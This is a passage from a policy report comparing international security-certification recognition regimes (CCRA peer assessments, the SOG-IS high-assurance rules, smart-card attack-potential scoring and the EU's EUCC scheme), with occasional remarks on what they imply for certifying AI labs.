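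Krummeck's and Dan's proposals both depend on access to the evaluation laboratory's work. Unlike a higher court, which can read the judge's reasons, CCRA members could not routinely see each other's confidential findings, let alone the source code that a second laboratory would need to repeat the analysis. Reproducible checklists appeal to states in this position because the states can judge the instructions without seeing the work. Such checklists would also appeal to states comparing examinations of AI labs, which have even more reason to keep their systems secret.

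Kurth's experience shows how a concern for comparability can limit an evaluation. He had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for general-purpose operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on the security functions, but agreeing on how to evaluate them was "hard to impossible", because the two systems they used as examples had different architectures, customers and development methods. When they discussed whether the evaluator of an open-source system could look at its source code, one national scheme's first reaction was that this would destroy the comparability of evaluations, even though anyone can read that code.

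Krummeck, Kurth and Araby all worked for a company that sells evaluations, and deeper evaluations mean more work for it. Corsec, which sells help with the American profiles, is more positive about them. It argues that the profiles' specific instructions demand more testing and design evidence than an ordinary EAL1 evaluation, and arguably more than EAL2, and that some of the design information matches what EAL4 requires. If this is right, a profile without an assurance level can still lead to a serious examination, but it remains unclear what happens when a product has an unusual weakness that the profile does not cover.

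### Profiles, certificates and members since 2014

The cPPs arrived slowly. In August 2013, eleven months after the vision statement, Kurth counted 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website, and none of them was a cPP. The first four came out in February 2015: two for drive encryption, one for network devices and one for firewalls. About 10 countries and 10 to 20 vendors had taken part in each technical community.

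By the end of 2025 the portal had announced three more, for databases, dedicated security components and hardcopy devices such as printers, and two add-on modules, one for managing drive encryption across an organisation and one for biometrics. The USB storage community, which started work in March 2014, put a draft out for review in August 2015, but the portal has not announced a finished profile. The application software community has published only drafts. Operating systems and smart cards, both on the industry paper's list in 2011, still have no cPP. In practice, the exception up to EAL4 is not available for products like these.

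Protection profiles of all kinds, including national ones, have spread much further. atsec's *As You Like It!*, written in 2017, puts the share of evaluations that claimed conformance to a profile at less than 5% ten years earlier, around 50% in 2012 and nearly 75% in 2017. Most of the increase came before the new arrangement, which confirmed a change already under way. In about 30% of evaluations, the product had to match the profile exactly, without additional functions. Some schemes had encouraged this since 2011.

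Deep evaluations also continued after the limit was lowered. jtsec's *CC Cert Stats 2019* breaks down the certificates issued that year, two years after the transition ended. Its figures imply a total of 364.

| Level | Certificates in 2019 | Share | Recognition under the CCRA without a cPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | 6 | 1.65% | In full |
| EAL2 | 56 | 15.38% | In full |
| EAL3 | 16 | 4.40% | Up to EAL2 |
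| EAL4 | 73 | 20.05% | Up to EAL2 |
| EAL5 | 51 | 14.01% | Up to EAL2 |
| EAL6 | 27 | 7.42% | Up to EAL2 |
| EAL7 | 0 | 0% | Up to EAL2 |
| Profile without a level | 135 | 37.09% | Tasks from EAL1 and EAL2 |

Almost 46% of the certificates were at EAL3 or above. Their developers paid for work that most CCRA members were not committed to recognising, presumably because particular customers or national rules demanded it, or because the European agreement covered it. Only 17% were at EAL1 or EAL2, the levels that the CCRA recognises in full. The market appears to have split between products that follow a profile and have no EAL, and products that go well beyond EAL2. The figures cover a single year and do not show how many developers repeated an evaluation in a second country, so they can't show whether Araby was right to predict higher costs.

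The reform did not drive members away. Singapore left in June 2015 because it could not provide enough staff and money for its programme, but it returned a year later. Ten other countries have joined since ratification:

- Qatar in 2016
- Ethiopia in 2017
- Poland in 2018
- Indonesia and Slovakia in 2019
- Belgium and Jordan in 2024
- Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus in 2025

Cyprus became the 36th member in August 2025, and the portal had announced no new members since then by the end of May 2026. All ten joined as accepting members. An accepting member now commits to less than Finland or Greece did in 2000. The lower limit may have made joining easier, though none of the announcements gives it as a reason.

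The number of countries that issue certificates has barely grown. Singapore began issuing them in 2019, and Poland and Qatar in 2023, but Britain and New Zealand stopped. The portal listed 17 issuing schemes in September 2013 and 18 in March 2023.

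## How CCRA members check each other's certification bodies

A country that wants to issue certificates under the CCRA must first let experts from other members inspect its certification body. This inspection is called shadow certification because the experts follow a real certification through the applicant's files and meetings. After admission, members carry out a similar inspection, called the periodic assessment, at least every five years. Both inspections give foreign officials access to papers they otherwise have no right to see, including the laboratory's confidential report.

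### Shadow certification

Annex G of the CCRA sets the conditions for admission, and its *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) explains how to apply them. The applicant writes to the chair of the Management Committee and promises to pay all the experts' costs, even if the application fails. It submits, in English, a description of its scheme, its quality manual, the legal basis of its authority and its rules for licensing laboratories and protecting trade secrets. It must also state that no law gives it or the products it certifies an unfair advantage.

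Annex G calls for two certificates that the applicant has already issued, but the 2020 procedure allows a template instead. This is a sensible concession, since few vendors will pay for a certificate that no other country recognises, but the experts may have very little finished work to judge.

The applicant then proposes at least two evaluations, from which the experts choose one. This lets the applicant offer its best work. The evaluations need not be finished, but the laboratory must have analysed most of the evidence. The procedure is inconsistent about how many evaluations the experts must review. One passage requires at least two, while others require only one, with papers from the second if the first does not show the whole process.

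The team has at least two experts, each with two or more years' experience as a certifier. An executive subcommittee coordinates the team, the Management Committee approves it, and other members may ask to send observers. The experts spend about four weeks reading the scheme's rules and up to two weeks at the certification body, where they read everything the certifier used to supervise the chosen evaluation:

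- the laboratory's work plan and the product's security target;
- the laboratory's technical reports and its reports of problems found along the way;
- the certifier's comments on those reports;
- minutes of meetings and the body's internal technical records.

The experts can see from these papers whether the certifier noticed gaps in the laboratory's work and made the laboratory fill them. If the certifier and the evaluators meet during the visit, the experts should attend.

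However, the foreign experts don't test the product. The procedure also rules out an independent review of the laboratory's work, because the laboratory's accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, covers it. The certification body only has to describe how it decides that its laboratories are competent. The experts therefore judge the certification body but rely on it and a national accreditation body to judge the laboratory.

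In 2013 Helmut Kurth complained that the CCRA had never specified how competent schemes and laboratories must be, and his complaint is still partly valid. The 2020 procedure sets a minimum level of experience for the visiting experts, but it requires only that the applicant's own certifiers be "competent for the functions they undertake". It only recommends training or examination requirements for individual evaluators. No step compares results between countries, for example by giving two schemes the same product.

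| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The subcommittee's chair answers the application | Two weeks after the subcommittee's next meeting |
| The experts visit the certification body | Two weeks |
| The experts deliver their report | One month after the visit |
| The applicant proposes how to correct any faults | 30 days |
| The applicant corrects them | Six months |
| The members vote | 75 days |

The experts find the applicant compliant, conditionally compliant or non-compliant. If they can't agree, the report gives both the majority and the minority opinion. If the applicant disputes a finding, the experts record the disagreement. Admission requires unanimous consent in the Management Committee, so even a member that has never issued a certificate can block an applicant.

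### Poland and Qatar

Poland and Qatar, the two most recent countries to pass this test, took quite different routes.

Poland joined as an accepting member in December 2018 and built its scheme with public money. Łukasiewicz – EMAG's *KSO3C* describes a 24.3 million złoty project, funded almost entirely by a state research fund, to set up two laboratories and a certification body and to certify at least two products. Three research institutes under the minister of digital affairs shared the work. NASK hosts the certification body, and the other two host the laboratories. This arrangement avoids the commercial influence that the Management Committee feared in 2006, but one minister supervised both the evaluators and the body that checks them.

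The CCRA's two-year waiting period ended for Poland in December 2020. According to NASK's *About us*, a team of experts representing both the CCRA and the SOG-IS agreement audited its certification body in 2021. SOG-IS has its own, stricter admission test for high assurance. The body also obtained accreditation on 2 November 2021 under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products. NASK's *Certyfikaty*, the body's list of certificates, contains only one from before Poland's admission, an EAL1 certificate that NASK approved in June 2021 for an applicant in Madrid.

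The members admitted Poland as an issuing country on 10 February 2023, at least 13 months after the audit. The time limits for the report, the corrections and the vote add up to less than 11 months. The difference may be the time the subcommittee needed to meet and discuss the report, and the second agreement may have added work. NASK reports that the audit confirmed its compliance and mentions no faults. The gap is the closest thing to a publicly visible delay, but it is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

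Qatar moved faster. It became an accepting member in 2015 or 2016 (its cyber security agency gives the earlier year). On 16 May 2022 the agency announced its first three accredited laboratories (Siddiqui, 2022). One was Qatari, and the other two, TÜV Informationstechnik and Beam Teknoloji, came from Germany and Turkey, which already issued certificates. The certification bodies of Malaysia and India then assessed the scheme and reported that it met all the requirements, according to the agency's statement in Gulf Times (2023). The portal announced Qatar's admission on 9 March 2023.

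Less than ten months had passed since the agency announced the laboratories. If the members took the full 75 days to vote, Qatar had satisfied the experts by late December 2022. That left about seven months for the laboratories to do most of the work on two evaluations and for the experts to prepare, visit and report, unless some of this had begun before the announcement. Using foreign laboratories probably helped, since they could bring experienced evaluators. But the experts could have seen only a short record of Qatar's own certifiers supervising the laboratories.

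### Periodic assessment and the need for consent

Annex D governs the checks after admission. Experts from other members use the evaluation and certification papers to examine how the certification body handled at least two products, and the body has six months to correct any faults they find. The Common Criteria Portal's official name for the procedure is "Voluntary Periodic Assessments" (*About The Common Criteria*).

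The assessed state must consent to the assessment, can object to the experts chosen, and may withdraw its consent after the assessment has begun. Some of these rights are justified. Several certification bodies belong to intelligence or defence organisations, which would be very unlikely to let foreign officials in without a right to refuse. Spain's, for example, is part of the National Intelligence Centre. A state may also have grounds to keep a particular country's experts away from its files. But the right to withdraw also lets a body that expects a bad verdict stop the assessment before the experts reach one.

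Withdrawing would probably alarm the other members, who could threaten to stop recognising the body's certificates. That threat is their only real means of pressure, because the CCRA is not binding. The European Union's scheme, the EUCC, has a firmer basis because EU law requires peer assessment of the bodies that issue certificates at the scheme's higher level.

For much of the inspection, the experts work through a checklist on the body's constitution and procedures. India's certification body, run by the government's STQC directorate, has turned this checklist into a form for its own audits. The auditors' names and the audit date are blank on the form, STQC's *Internal Audit Report* (2024), but 26 of the 28 items are already marked "Y" for yes. The evidence beside each verdict is a reference to STQC's own manuals, procedures and forms. Citing these documents is reasonable for most items,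 which concern whether a document or rule exists, but it makes less sense for the item on whether the body has disclosed protected information without authorisation. A clause in a manual cannot show whether that has happened, and the checklist requires visiting experts to ask for all complaints against the body.

STQC's form shows how much of the checklist a certification body can satisfy with good paperwork. It does not show that India had an easy assessment, because visiting experts reach their own verdicts. The experts learn more about the quality of supervision from the files on individual products, so the number of products matters.

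Those files are sensitive because the laboratory's reports on an unfinished evaluation may describe flaws that the developer hasn't fixed yet. For shadow certifications, the applicant arranges any non-disclosure agreements before the visit. It can send the papers to the experts or let them read the papers only on its premises. If it can't share an internal scheme document, it can supply a version without the sensitive parts. If some experts aren't allowed into secure areas, the CCRA advises against letting in only the rest of the team.

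The experts' own report is confidential too. At admission it goes to the subcommittee and then to the Management Committee, and the public learns only whether the country has been admitted. Reports on existing members are also confidential. A buyer in Canada who relies on a Turkish certificate can't find out what the last experts to visit Ankara criticised, although the Canadian government can. This secrecy makes it easier for states to open their files, and states certifying AI labs would probably insist on it, since the equivalent papers would describe how a lab protects its model weights.

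### What two products in five years can reveal

Two products may be a large part of a small scheme's output. Since Poland's admission, NASK has listed four dated certificates, two from 2023 and two from 2024, so experts who examined two of them would see half. In a busy scheme the share is much smaller. jtsec counted 364 certificates for 2019, which is about 20 per issuing country, or 100 in the five years between assessments. France issues far more. On sec-certs' Common Criteria list, a French certificate dated 1 June 2026 was already number 49 for the year. If France numbers its certificates consecutively, it is on course to issue more than 500 in five years, and two products would be less than 0.5% of them.

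Suppose a tenth of a body's certificates are defective, meaning that the laboratory missed something it should have found and the certifier didn't notice. If the experts pick two certificates at random, the chance that both are sound is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so they will miss the problem about four times in five. In general, if a share *p* of certificates is defective and the experts check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding no defect is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

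| Share of certificates that are defective | Chance of missing the problem with 2 checks | With 10 checks | With 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 4% |
| 25% | 56% | 6% | Below 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

If a tenth of certificates were defective, the experts would have to check 29 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one defective certificate. They check two per assessment, with one assessment every five years, so this would take more than 70 years.

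The calculation assumes that experts recognise every defect in the files they open. They read documents but do not repeat tests, so they will probably overlook some. If they recognise only half, the chance of missing the problem with two checks rises from 81% to 90%. Selection may not be random either, and at admission it clearly isn't, because the applicant proposes the candidates.

The calculation is also unfair in another way, because the experts are mainly looking for faults in how a body works, and such faults tend to affect many files at once. If certifiers routinely approve laboratory reports without comment, a single file may be enough to show it. If a fault affects 80% of files, two random checks would miss it only 4% of the time. The procedure is therefore reasonably good at detecting a certification body that does not supervise its laboratories at all, but poor at detecting one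 that usually supervises them and sometimes lets weak work through, perhaps from one careless laboratory or in one difficult type of product. Buyers may be more likely to encounter the second kind of failure.

### The record of admissions and sanctions

There appears to be no public record of a CCRA certification body failing an assessment or being suspended. Britain and New Zealand stopped issuing certificates, but gave other reasons in their announcements on the Common Criteria Portal. Britain cited limited demand and better uses for its resources, and New Zealand said it wanted its status to reflect how much work it did. In September 2026, the portal's *Members of the CCRA* listed 18 issuing and 18 accepting members and marked none as suspended.

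This clean record is hard to interpret, because a failure would leave few public traces. An applicant that failed would remain an accepting member, just like a country that had never applied. An existing body with serious faults would have six months to correct them in private, and if it could not, it could give up its status. Nothing suggests that Britain or New Zealand gave up their status for this reason, but an outsider would have trouble telling if they had.

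One full round of assessments checks two products from each of the 18 issuing countries, or 36 in total. If a tenth of certificates in every country were defective, and the experts could recognise the defects, the chance of finding at least one in a single round would be about 98%. The members have had time for several rounds since 2000. Either defects are much rarer than one in ten, or the experts don't recognise them, or the experts have found some and the bodies concerned have dealt with them quietly. The confidential reports would help show which explanation is true, but only the members can read them.

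## The SOG-IS agreement: European recognition at the highest levels

The CCRA's experts read a certification body's files but do not examine its laboratories. The SOG-IS agreement, between a smaller group of European governments, allows further checks before the group accepts a body's certificates above EAL4. The group's experts can visit the laboratories, and the applicant may have to attack a product the other members choose. These rules are in version 3 of the agreement, which dates from January 2010 and, according to BSI, took effect that April.

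The agreement came more than four years before the CCRA's cut from EAL4 to EAL2, so it was not a European response to it. It may have made the cut easier for European members to accept, because their smart-card makers did not need the CCRA for high-level recognition within Europe.

Version 3 narrowed recognition, which version 2 had allowed up to EAL7 for any kind of product. After April 2010, a French agency considering a German firewall certified at EAL5 only had to accept the evaluation up to EAL4.

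### EAL4 for most products, up to EAL7 for a few

The 2010 SOG-IS agreement commits members to recognise certificates up to EAL4 for all IT products. Members recognise higher levels only within a technical domain, a family of products whose evaluators need the same skills, especially for finding vulnerabilities. A certification body needs separate approval for each domain.

ANSSI's *International Agreements*, a page by the French cybersecurity agency, lists two domains:

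- **Smart cards and similar devices.** Much of their security depends on hardware that an attacker can hold and take apart. The domain also includes the chips that protect keys inside a computer.
- **Hardware devices with security boxes.** These keep their sensitive parts inside a protective casing. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020) has annexes on payment terminals, modules that store cryptographic keys, smart meters and tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel.

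The smart-card domain existed from the start, and the security-box domain came later. According to BSI's account, whose details date from September 2014, the security-box domain was still being set up and few certification bodies had approval for high levels.

| Country of the certification body | Recognised up to EAL4 under version 3 | Recognised up to EAL7 for smart cards |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | April 2010 | April 2010 |
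| Spain | April 2010 | May 2013 |
| Italy | December 2010 | No |
| Norway, Sweden | May 2013 | No |

### The test for high-level recognition

Annex G.5 of the new text closed a gap in version 2, which had allowed recognition up to EAL7 without any test above EAL4. Before a body can apply for a technical domain, it must have held recognition up to EAL4 for more than a year and issued at least three recognised certificates. It then normally undergoes a shadow certification in each domain, at the high level it is applying for. The Management Committee may add two further checks:

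- Experts visit the laboratories and talk to the staff to judge their technical skill.
- The applicant carries out a vulnerability analysis, using the members' shared attack methods, on products that the committee selects.

The vulnerability analysis is more revealing than the paperwork, which shows only whether a certifier asked sensible questions. Attacking an unfamiliar chip tests whether the people in a scheme can find a weakness. The committee could choose a chip whose weaknesses its members already know, though the text doesn't include this suggestion. Both checks are optional, so the committee decides how strict the test is.

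France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom kept their status from version 2 of the agreement for five years without first passing the assessment, which the other members were supposed to carry out within that time. Spain was already a candidate for the smart-card domain in January 2010, but BSI recognised its high-level certificates only from May 2013. The gap of more than three years suggests that the assessment was more than a formality, although the delay may have had other causes.

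Annex D also gives the committee graded sanctions. If a periodic assessment finds shortcomings that make a body's certificates less reliable, the committee can lower the highest level at which members recognise them, remove a technical domain or suspend the body's status. The body has at most six months to correct the faults, after which the committee may withdraw its status permanently. Annex D does not require unanimity for this, so under the general voting rule two-thirds of the members could probably overrule the country concerned.

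However, as under the CCRA, that country can refuse the assessment or stop it halfway. Members could then only refuse the body's certificates individually. The SOG-IS agreement has no more legal force than the CCRA.

### How evaluators rate an attack

EAL6 and EAL7 require a product to withstand high-strength attacks. If France and Germany disagreed about which attacks count as high-strength, an EAL6 certificate would mean different things in the two countries. According to a presentation at CARDIS 2012, a conference on smart-card research, some of the most important work in the field is agreeing on which attacks to try and how to interpret the results.

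Chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers did this work in an informal group. Merle writes in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* that the group aimed to make results comparable. SOG-IS later took over the group and made its documents part of the agreement. By 2010 the smart-card domain had seven shared documents, five of them mandatory, including a catalogue of attacks and a points system for rating them.

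The current version of the points system is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It outlines nine families of attack. In one, the attacker cuts into the chip and taps its wiring. In another, the attacker measures the chip's power consumption and works out the secret key from small variations. Evaluators have to consider all nine but agree with the certification body on which attacks to carry out, and ENISA encourages them to look for new ones. The certification bodies hold the detailed descriptions and examples of ratings, which are not public.

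Evaluators give each attack two scores. The identification score covers the effort of finding the attack and showing that it works, and the exploitation score covers the effort of repeating it on another card, assuming a different attacker has full instructions. The general Common Criteria methodology does not separate these phases, but banks and passport authorities need to know how dangerous an attack becomes once someone has published it.

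In one of ENISA's examples, an attacker exposes a chip that has a weak access check and fires a laser at the right moment. This disturbs the check and lets the attacker in without the correct password.

| Factor | Evaluator's assessment | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a month to find, less than a week to repeat | 3 | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient, but not expert | 2 | 2 |
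| Knowledge of the chip | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, typically €10,000 to €200,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Special test chips | Not needed | 0 | Not applicable |
| **Total** | | **8** | **10** |

The two scores add up to 18. A chip resists only attacks of basic strength if the easiest feasible attack scores 16 to 20 points. The range is 21 to 24 for enhanced-basic strength and 25 to 30 for moderate, while high strength requires every feasible attack to score at least 31. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, still presented the same thresholds in May 2026. The chip in the example would therefore fail at EAL6. ENISA then imagines the same chip glued to a second one, so that the two are hard to separate without damage. This adds six points, but the chip is still seven points short.

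To see what 31 points requires, suppose the laser attack took just as long but needed an expert (9 points instead of 4) and equipment costing more than €200,000 (11 instead of 7). The total would be 27. If the attacker also needed design documents that only certain teams at the manufacturer can see, this would add four points for identification and normally none for exploitation, because the instructions would already contain any details the attacker needed. The total would be 31, and the chip would pass. But if the manufacturer also gave those documents to customers under a non-disclosure agreement, they would add only two points, and the chip would fail with 29.

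Assigning the points still requires judgement, because evaluators must decide who counts as an expert and how well a company guards its documents. The developer can challenge a rating before certification. If the developer and the evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides.

How the card is used also matters. Suppose an attacker needs a week to extract the key from a stolen card. If the card holds only its own key and the issuer blocks the card within days, the attack is useless, and ENISA's rules treat it as beyond even a high-strength attacker. If the card holds a key shared by the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still succeed.

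This method partly resolves the dispute between Krummeck and his critics over checklists. The catalogue sets a minimum, but the evaluator still has to search for unknown weaknesses, and certifiers in different countries can use the points as a common basis for debating the result.

However, manufacturers helped to write the scale used to decide whether their own chips pass, and they benefit when attacks on those chips score high. Certification bodies and laboratories also took part, which limits this influence, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the detailed examples are secret. The secrecy is understandable, since a full description of an attack would also help attackers.

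Ratings also go out of date. Tools become cheaper, and once a new attack is well known, evaluators stop giving points for the effort of inventing it. *The new paradigm of security certification of chip-based identity documents*, a paper by the digital security industry association Eurosmart, warns that a SOG-IS certificate proves only that a product was secure enough on the day of certification. It gives the example of passport software that enters use a year after certification and is installed in new passports for three years, with each passport then used for another ten. The last of these passports would end up relying on a 14-year-old evaluation. Researchers have found serious flaws in certified chips years after certification.

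### Why smart cards suited high-level recognition

The smart-card industry was concentrated enough for its main companies to meet in one group with their evaluators. The companies' products also resemble each other in ways that matter to an attacker, since they all hold secrets and must protect themselves while in the attacker's hands. A laboratory that has learned to attack one chip with a laser can use much of that skill on the next. Firewalls and operating systems vary more, as Kurth found when he tried to agree on evaluation methods for operating systems.

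According to Eurosmart, European and national rules require the software in passports, residence permits and identity cards to reach at least EAL4, with the vulnerability analysis from the highest levels. Recognition under the agreement includes this added analysis for a passport chip, but covers only the ordinary EAL4 tasks for a firewall. Banks are also major buyers of smart cards, and Eurosmart notes that they are more used to managing the remaining risk than governments are.

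The way companies build smart cards probably gave them another reason to want recognition. One company may make the chip, another the operating system and a third the application. Each later evaluation builds on the previous certificate, and the first laboratory writes a report for the next laboratory explaining what it found and what the next developer must do. Without recognition, a French laboratory evaluating software on a German-certified chip might have to attack the chip again. Testing such a combined product takes about one to three person-months when the chip's certificate is recognized, while testing a new chip alone takes about three.

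This special report is a useful precedent because it passes technical findings between laboratories without making them public. AI labs could use something similar where one lab depends on another company's data centre. They are also few, and probably face many of the same attackers. But a chip evaluator can destroy several identical samples to find a weakness, which nobody could do with a working AI lab.

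### Who must accept which certificate

The two agreements overlap, so a certificate's value depends on the product type, the level, the issuing body and the intended use. Suppose BSI issued four certificates in 2025, when it was approved for high-level smart-card certificates.

| Certificate | What other SOG-IS members accept | What CCRA members outside SOG-IS accept |
|---|---|---|
| A firewall at EAL4 that follows no collaborative profile | Everything up to EAL4 | Tasks up to EAL2, plus flaw remediation |
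| A smart-card chip at EAL6 | Everything up to EAL6 | Tasks up to EAL2, plus flaw remediation |
| A network device that follows a collaborative profile | Everything, since such profiles stay within EAL4 | Everything the profile requires |
| A database at EAL4, under consideration for protecting classified information | Each member may refuse the certificate for that use | Each member may refuse the certificate for that use |

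If an Italian body without approval for smart cards had certified the chip, other SOG-IS members would have had to accept the evaluation only up to EAL4. If the network device's certificate came from Canada, SOG-IS would not apply, and European governments would recognise the certificate under the CCRA.

Recognition of the chip's certificate can be limited even when both countries use the same evaluation method. BSI's *International cooperation within the scope of SOGIS-MRA* explains that the European working group can introduce its documents into the CCRA as supporting documents. Japanese and German evaluators might therefore rate an attack in the same way, yet neither government would have to accept the other's EAL6 certificate in full. A shared method was not enough, and SOG-IS members could also test each other's ability to use it.

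### The French-German agreement on shorter evaluations

France and Germany have also agreed to recognise much lighter evaluations, in which the laboratory has a fixed amount of time. ANSSI introduced its scheme, the CSPN, more than ten years before BSI introduced the BSZ in 2021. ANSSI and BSI (2022) say the French scheme is meant to make certification easier for manufacturers. The scheme reduces preparation and concentrates testing on the parts of the product that matter most to its security claims.

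ANSSI and BSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022), dated 23 March and signed on 7 June, sets the default evaluation at 25 person-days, plus ten if important security functions use cryptography. The laboratory tries to break the product with attacks of the strength used at EAL4, but it does not review the design documents that EAL4 requires. Developers may not change the product during the evaluation, even to correct a bug, whereas in a full Common Criteria evaluation they can usually fix a flaw and continue.

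Neither agency had to pass a shadow certification. Each also accepted the other's certificates from the previous 36 months, even if some did not fully meet the new common requirements. The two had cooperated closely for years, which probably explains why they were content with regular technical meetings. They planned to consider peer reviews after two years, but the articles of the second version, ANSSI and BSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2024), do not provide for any.

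The second version builds on a new European standard for fixed-time evaluations. It also lets the agencies agree on additional technical rules that new certificates must follow to gain recognition. ANSSI and BSI agree on how to test many products, but each can still insist on its own rules for particular ones. Under their *Exemptions from Recognition* (2024), BSI does not accept French certificates issued under ANSSI's special rules for cloud services or mobile apps.

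Both versions had a two-year term, and the agencies intended to make the agreement permanent if it worked well. The second term should have ended in 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it. The German scheme continues, and the programme for the ICCC session *BSI Scheme for Fixed-Time Certification* (2026) included a report on its progress in September.

### What force the agreement has in late 2026

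The SOG-IS agreement remains in force until its members unanimously end it, but its role is now much smaller. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that national schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. New Common Criteria certificates in the EU now come from the EU's own scheme, the EUCC, under which EU law governs recognition.

The older certificates remain, including one that BSI issued for version 11.0 of the genugate firewall about a week before the change and that is valid until 2031. Another late example is the chip operating system of MK Smart, a Vietnamese company. Biometric Update's *MK Smart, Aventra gain high-assurance certifications for digital identity markets* reported in April that Spain had certified it at EAL5+ with recognition under SOG-IS. The agreement could matter for products like these for several more years, although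 it still depends on the members' willingness to honour it.

The EU replaced SOG-IS partly because of its limited membership. Recital 68 of the EU's Cybersecurity Act calls SOG-IS the most important model for recognising security certificates, but adds that it included only some member states and was therefore less effective for the single market. The EU kept most of the technical work. The Commission's regulation on the EUCC builds on SOG-IS procedures and documents, and ENISA's *EUCC certification scheme* still lists smart cards and similar devices as a technical domain.

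## The EUCC scheme: recognition made binding by EU law

A CCRA or SOG-IS member that doubts a foreign certificate can refuse it and cannot be taken to court for doing so. Except in matters of national security, EU countries can no longer refuse certificates issued under the EU's own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC. Article 56 of the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act requires every member state to recognise any certificate issued under a European scheme.

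### How the EUCC replaced the national schemes

The Act provides the framework, and the Commission wrote the rules for Common Criteria products in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The change took two years:

- On 27 February 2024 the regulation entered into force, and national authorities could start approving certification bodies and laboratories.
- On 27 February 2025 the EUCC itself began to apply. From then on, national schemes could not start certifying any product that it covers.
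- On 27 February 2026 the national schemes reached the deadline for finishing certifications they had already begun.

National certificates issued in time remain valid until they expire, but member states may not create new national schemes for the same products. France's ANSSI issued the first two EUCC certificates about six weeks after the scheme opened, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. One was for a Thales smart card used in tachographs.

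The Act provides some means of enforcing the duty to recognise certificates. Each member state must have an authority that can enter the premises of laboratories and certificate holders, withdraw certificates and impose penalties. A company can also go to court over an authority's decision on whether to recognise its certificate. The EU could make recognition binding because its members already had shared laws and a shared court. The United States, Britain and Japan have no comparable court that could make one of them accept another's certificate for an AI lab.

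### "Substantial" and "high"

The EUCC regulation sorts certificates by the depth of the laboratory's vulnerability analysis. The Common Criteria define five grades of this analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and each EAL includes one of them.

| Vulnerability analysis | Attacks the product must resist | Normally part of | EUCC level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic, using weaknesses found in public sources | EAL1 | Substantial |
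| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | EAL2, EAL3 | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | EAL4 | High |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | EAL5 | High |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | EAL6, EAL7 | High |

"High" therefore covers a wide range, from an ordinary EAL4 evaluation to one that tests a passport chip against the hardest attacks. Buyers can tell these apart because the certificate and the EUCC label both give the AVA_VAN grade. Certificates must also list every task added to the evaluation and may not use the plus sign, as in "EAL4+", which doesn't show what the laboratory added.

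The EUCC limits what certification bodies may issue, whereas the SOG-IS agreement limited what other countries had to recognise. Member states must recognise the whole of any certificate issued under the EUCC. A body can issue a certificate at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 only if the product belongs to one of the two technical domains taken over from SOG-IS, follows a protection profile listed for this purpose, or qualifies as an exceptional case.

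genua would face this restriction if it wanted the same high-strength attacks in its next certificate. The genugate firewall belongs to neither domain. The list of profiles, which the Commission last updated in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), covers only devices for remote electronic signatures and cryptographic modules. The German authority would have to accept that the case was exceptional and approve the evaluation method. If it did, France and Italy would have to recognise the high-strength attacks, which the SOG-IS agreement never required for a firewall. If it did not, genua could still get a "high" certificate at AVA_VAN.3.

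The certification body must also check that the chosen level suits the risk of the product's intended use. This makes an EUCC certificate slightly more useful for judging whether a product is safe enough for a particular purpose, although the buyer's network may differ from the one the developer had in mind.

### Who may issue certificates

At the "substantial" level, any certification body, including a private company, may issue certificates once its national accreditation body has confirmed its competence. Applus+ Laboratories, for example, advertises itself in *What is EUCC Certification?* as a certification body at "substantial" and as a laboratory at both levels. The regulation requires evaluation and certification to be independent of each other, whereas the CCRA's committee rejected commercial certification bodies altogether in 2006.

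At the "high" assurance level, the national authority issues certificates itself, approves each one in advance, or delegates the task to another body. It must first interview the certification body's staff and review at least one pilot certification. It must also test the laboratory in a similar way, with a pilot evaluation. The EUCC is therefore stricter about laboratories than the CCRA, whose admission procedure relies on accreditation to establish their competence.

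The EUCC gives other states less control over the approval of certification bodies than the CCRA does. Under the CCRA, every member must consent to a new certification body, after foreign experts have followed its work. Under the EUCC regulation, each state authorises its own certification bodies without a vote by the others, which can only review its authorisation reports as part of wider peer reviews.

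| | CCRA | SOG-IS agreement | EUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | None | Binding on all EU states |
| Private certification bodies | Rejected by a committee decision in 2006 | Only government bodies can be members | Allowed, with more state control at "high" |
| Inspection by other countries' experts | At least every five years, if the state consents | The state can refuse or stop it | At least every five years at "high", with no right to refuse |
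| Flaws found after certification | Mainly a matter for each national scheme | Mainly a matter for each national scheme | Common duties to analyse, report and fix them |
| Suspending or withdrawing a certificate | Mainly a matter for each national scheme | Mainly a matter for each national scheme | Common grounds and time limits |

### Compulsory checks and their gaps

The duty to recognise every certificate makes a lax certification body more dangerous. A developer can choose a body in any member state, and the other 26 states must accept the result. Recital 70 of the Cybersecurity Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity certification network*, calls for uniform rules to prevent "certification shopping" between stricter and more lenient countries.

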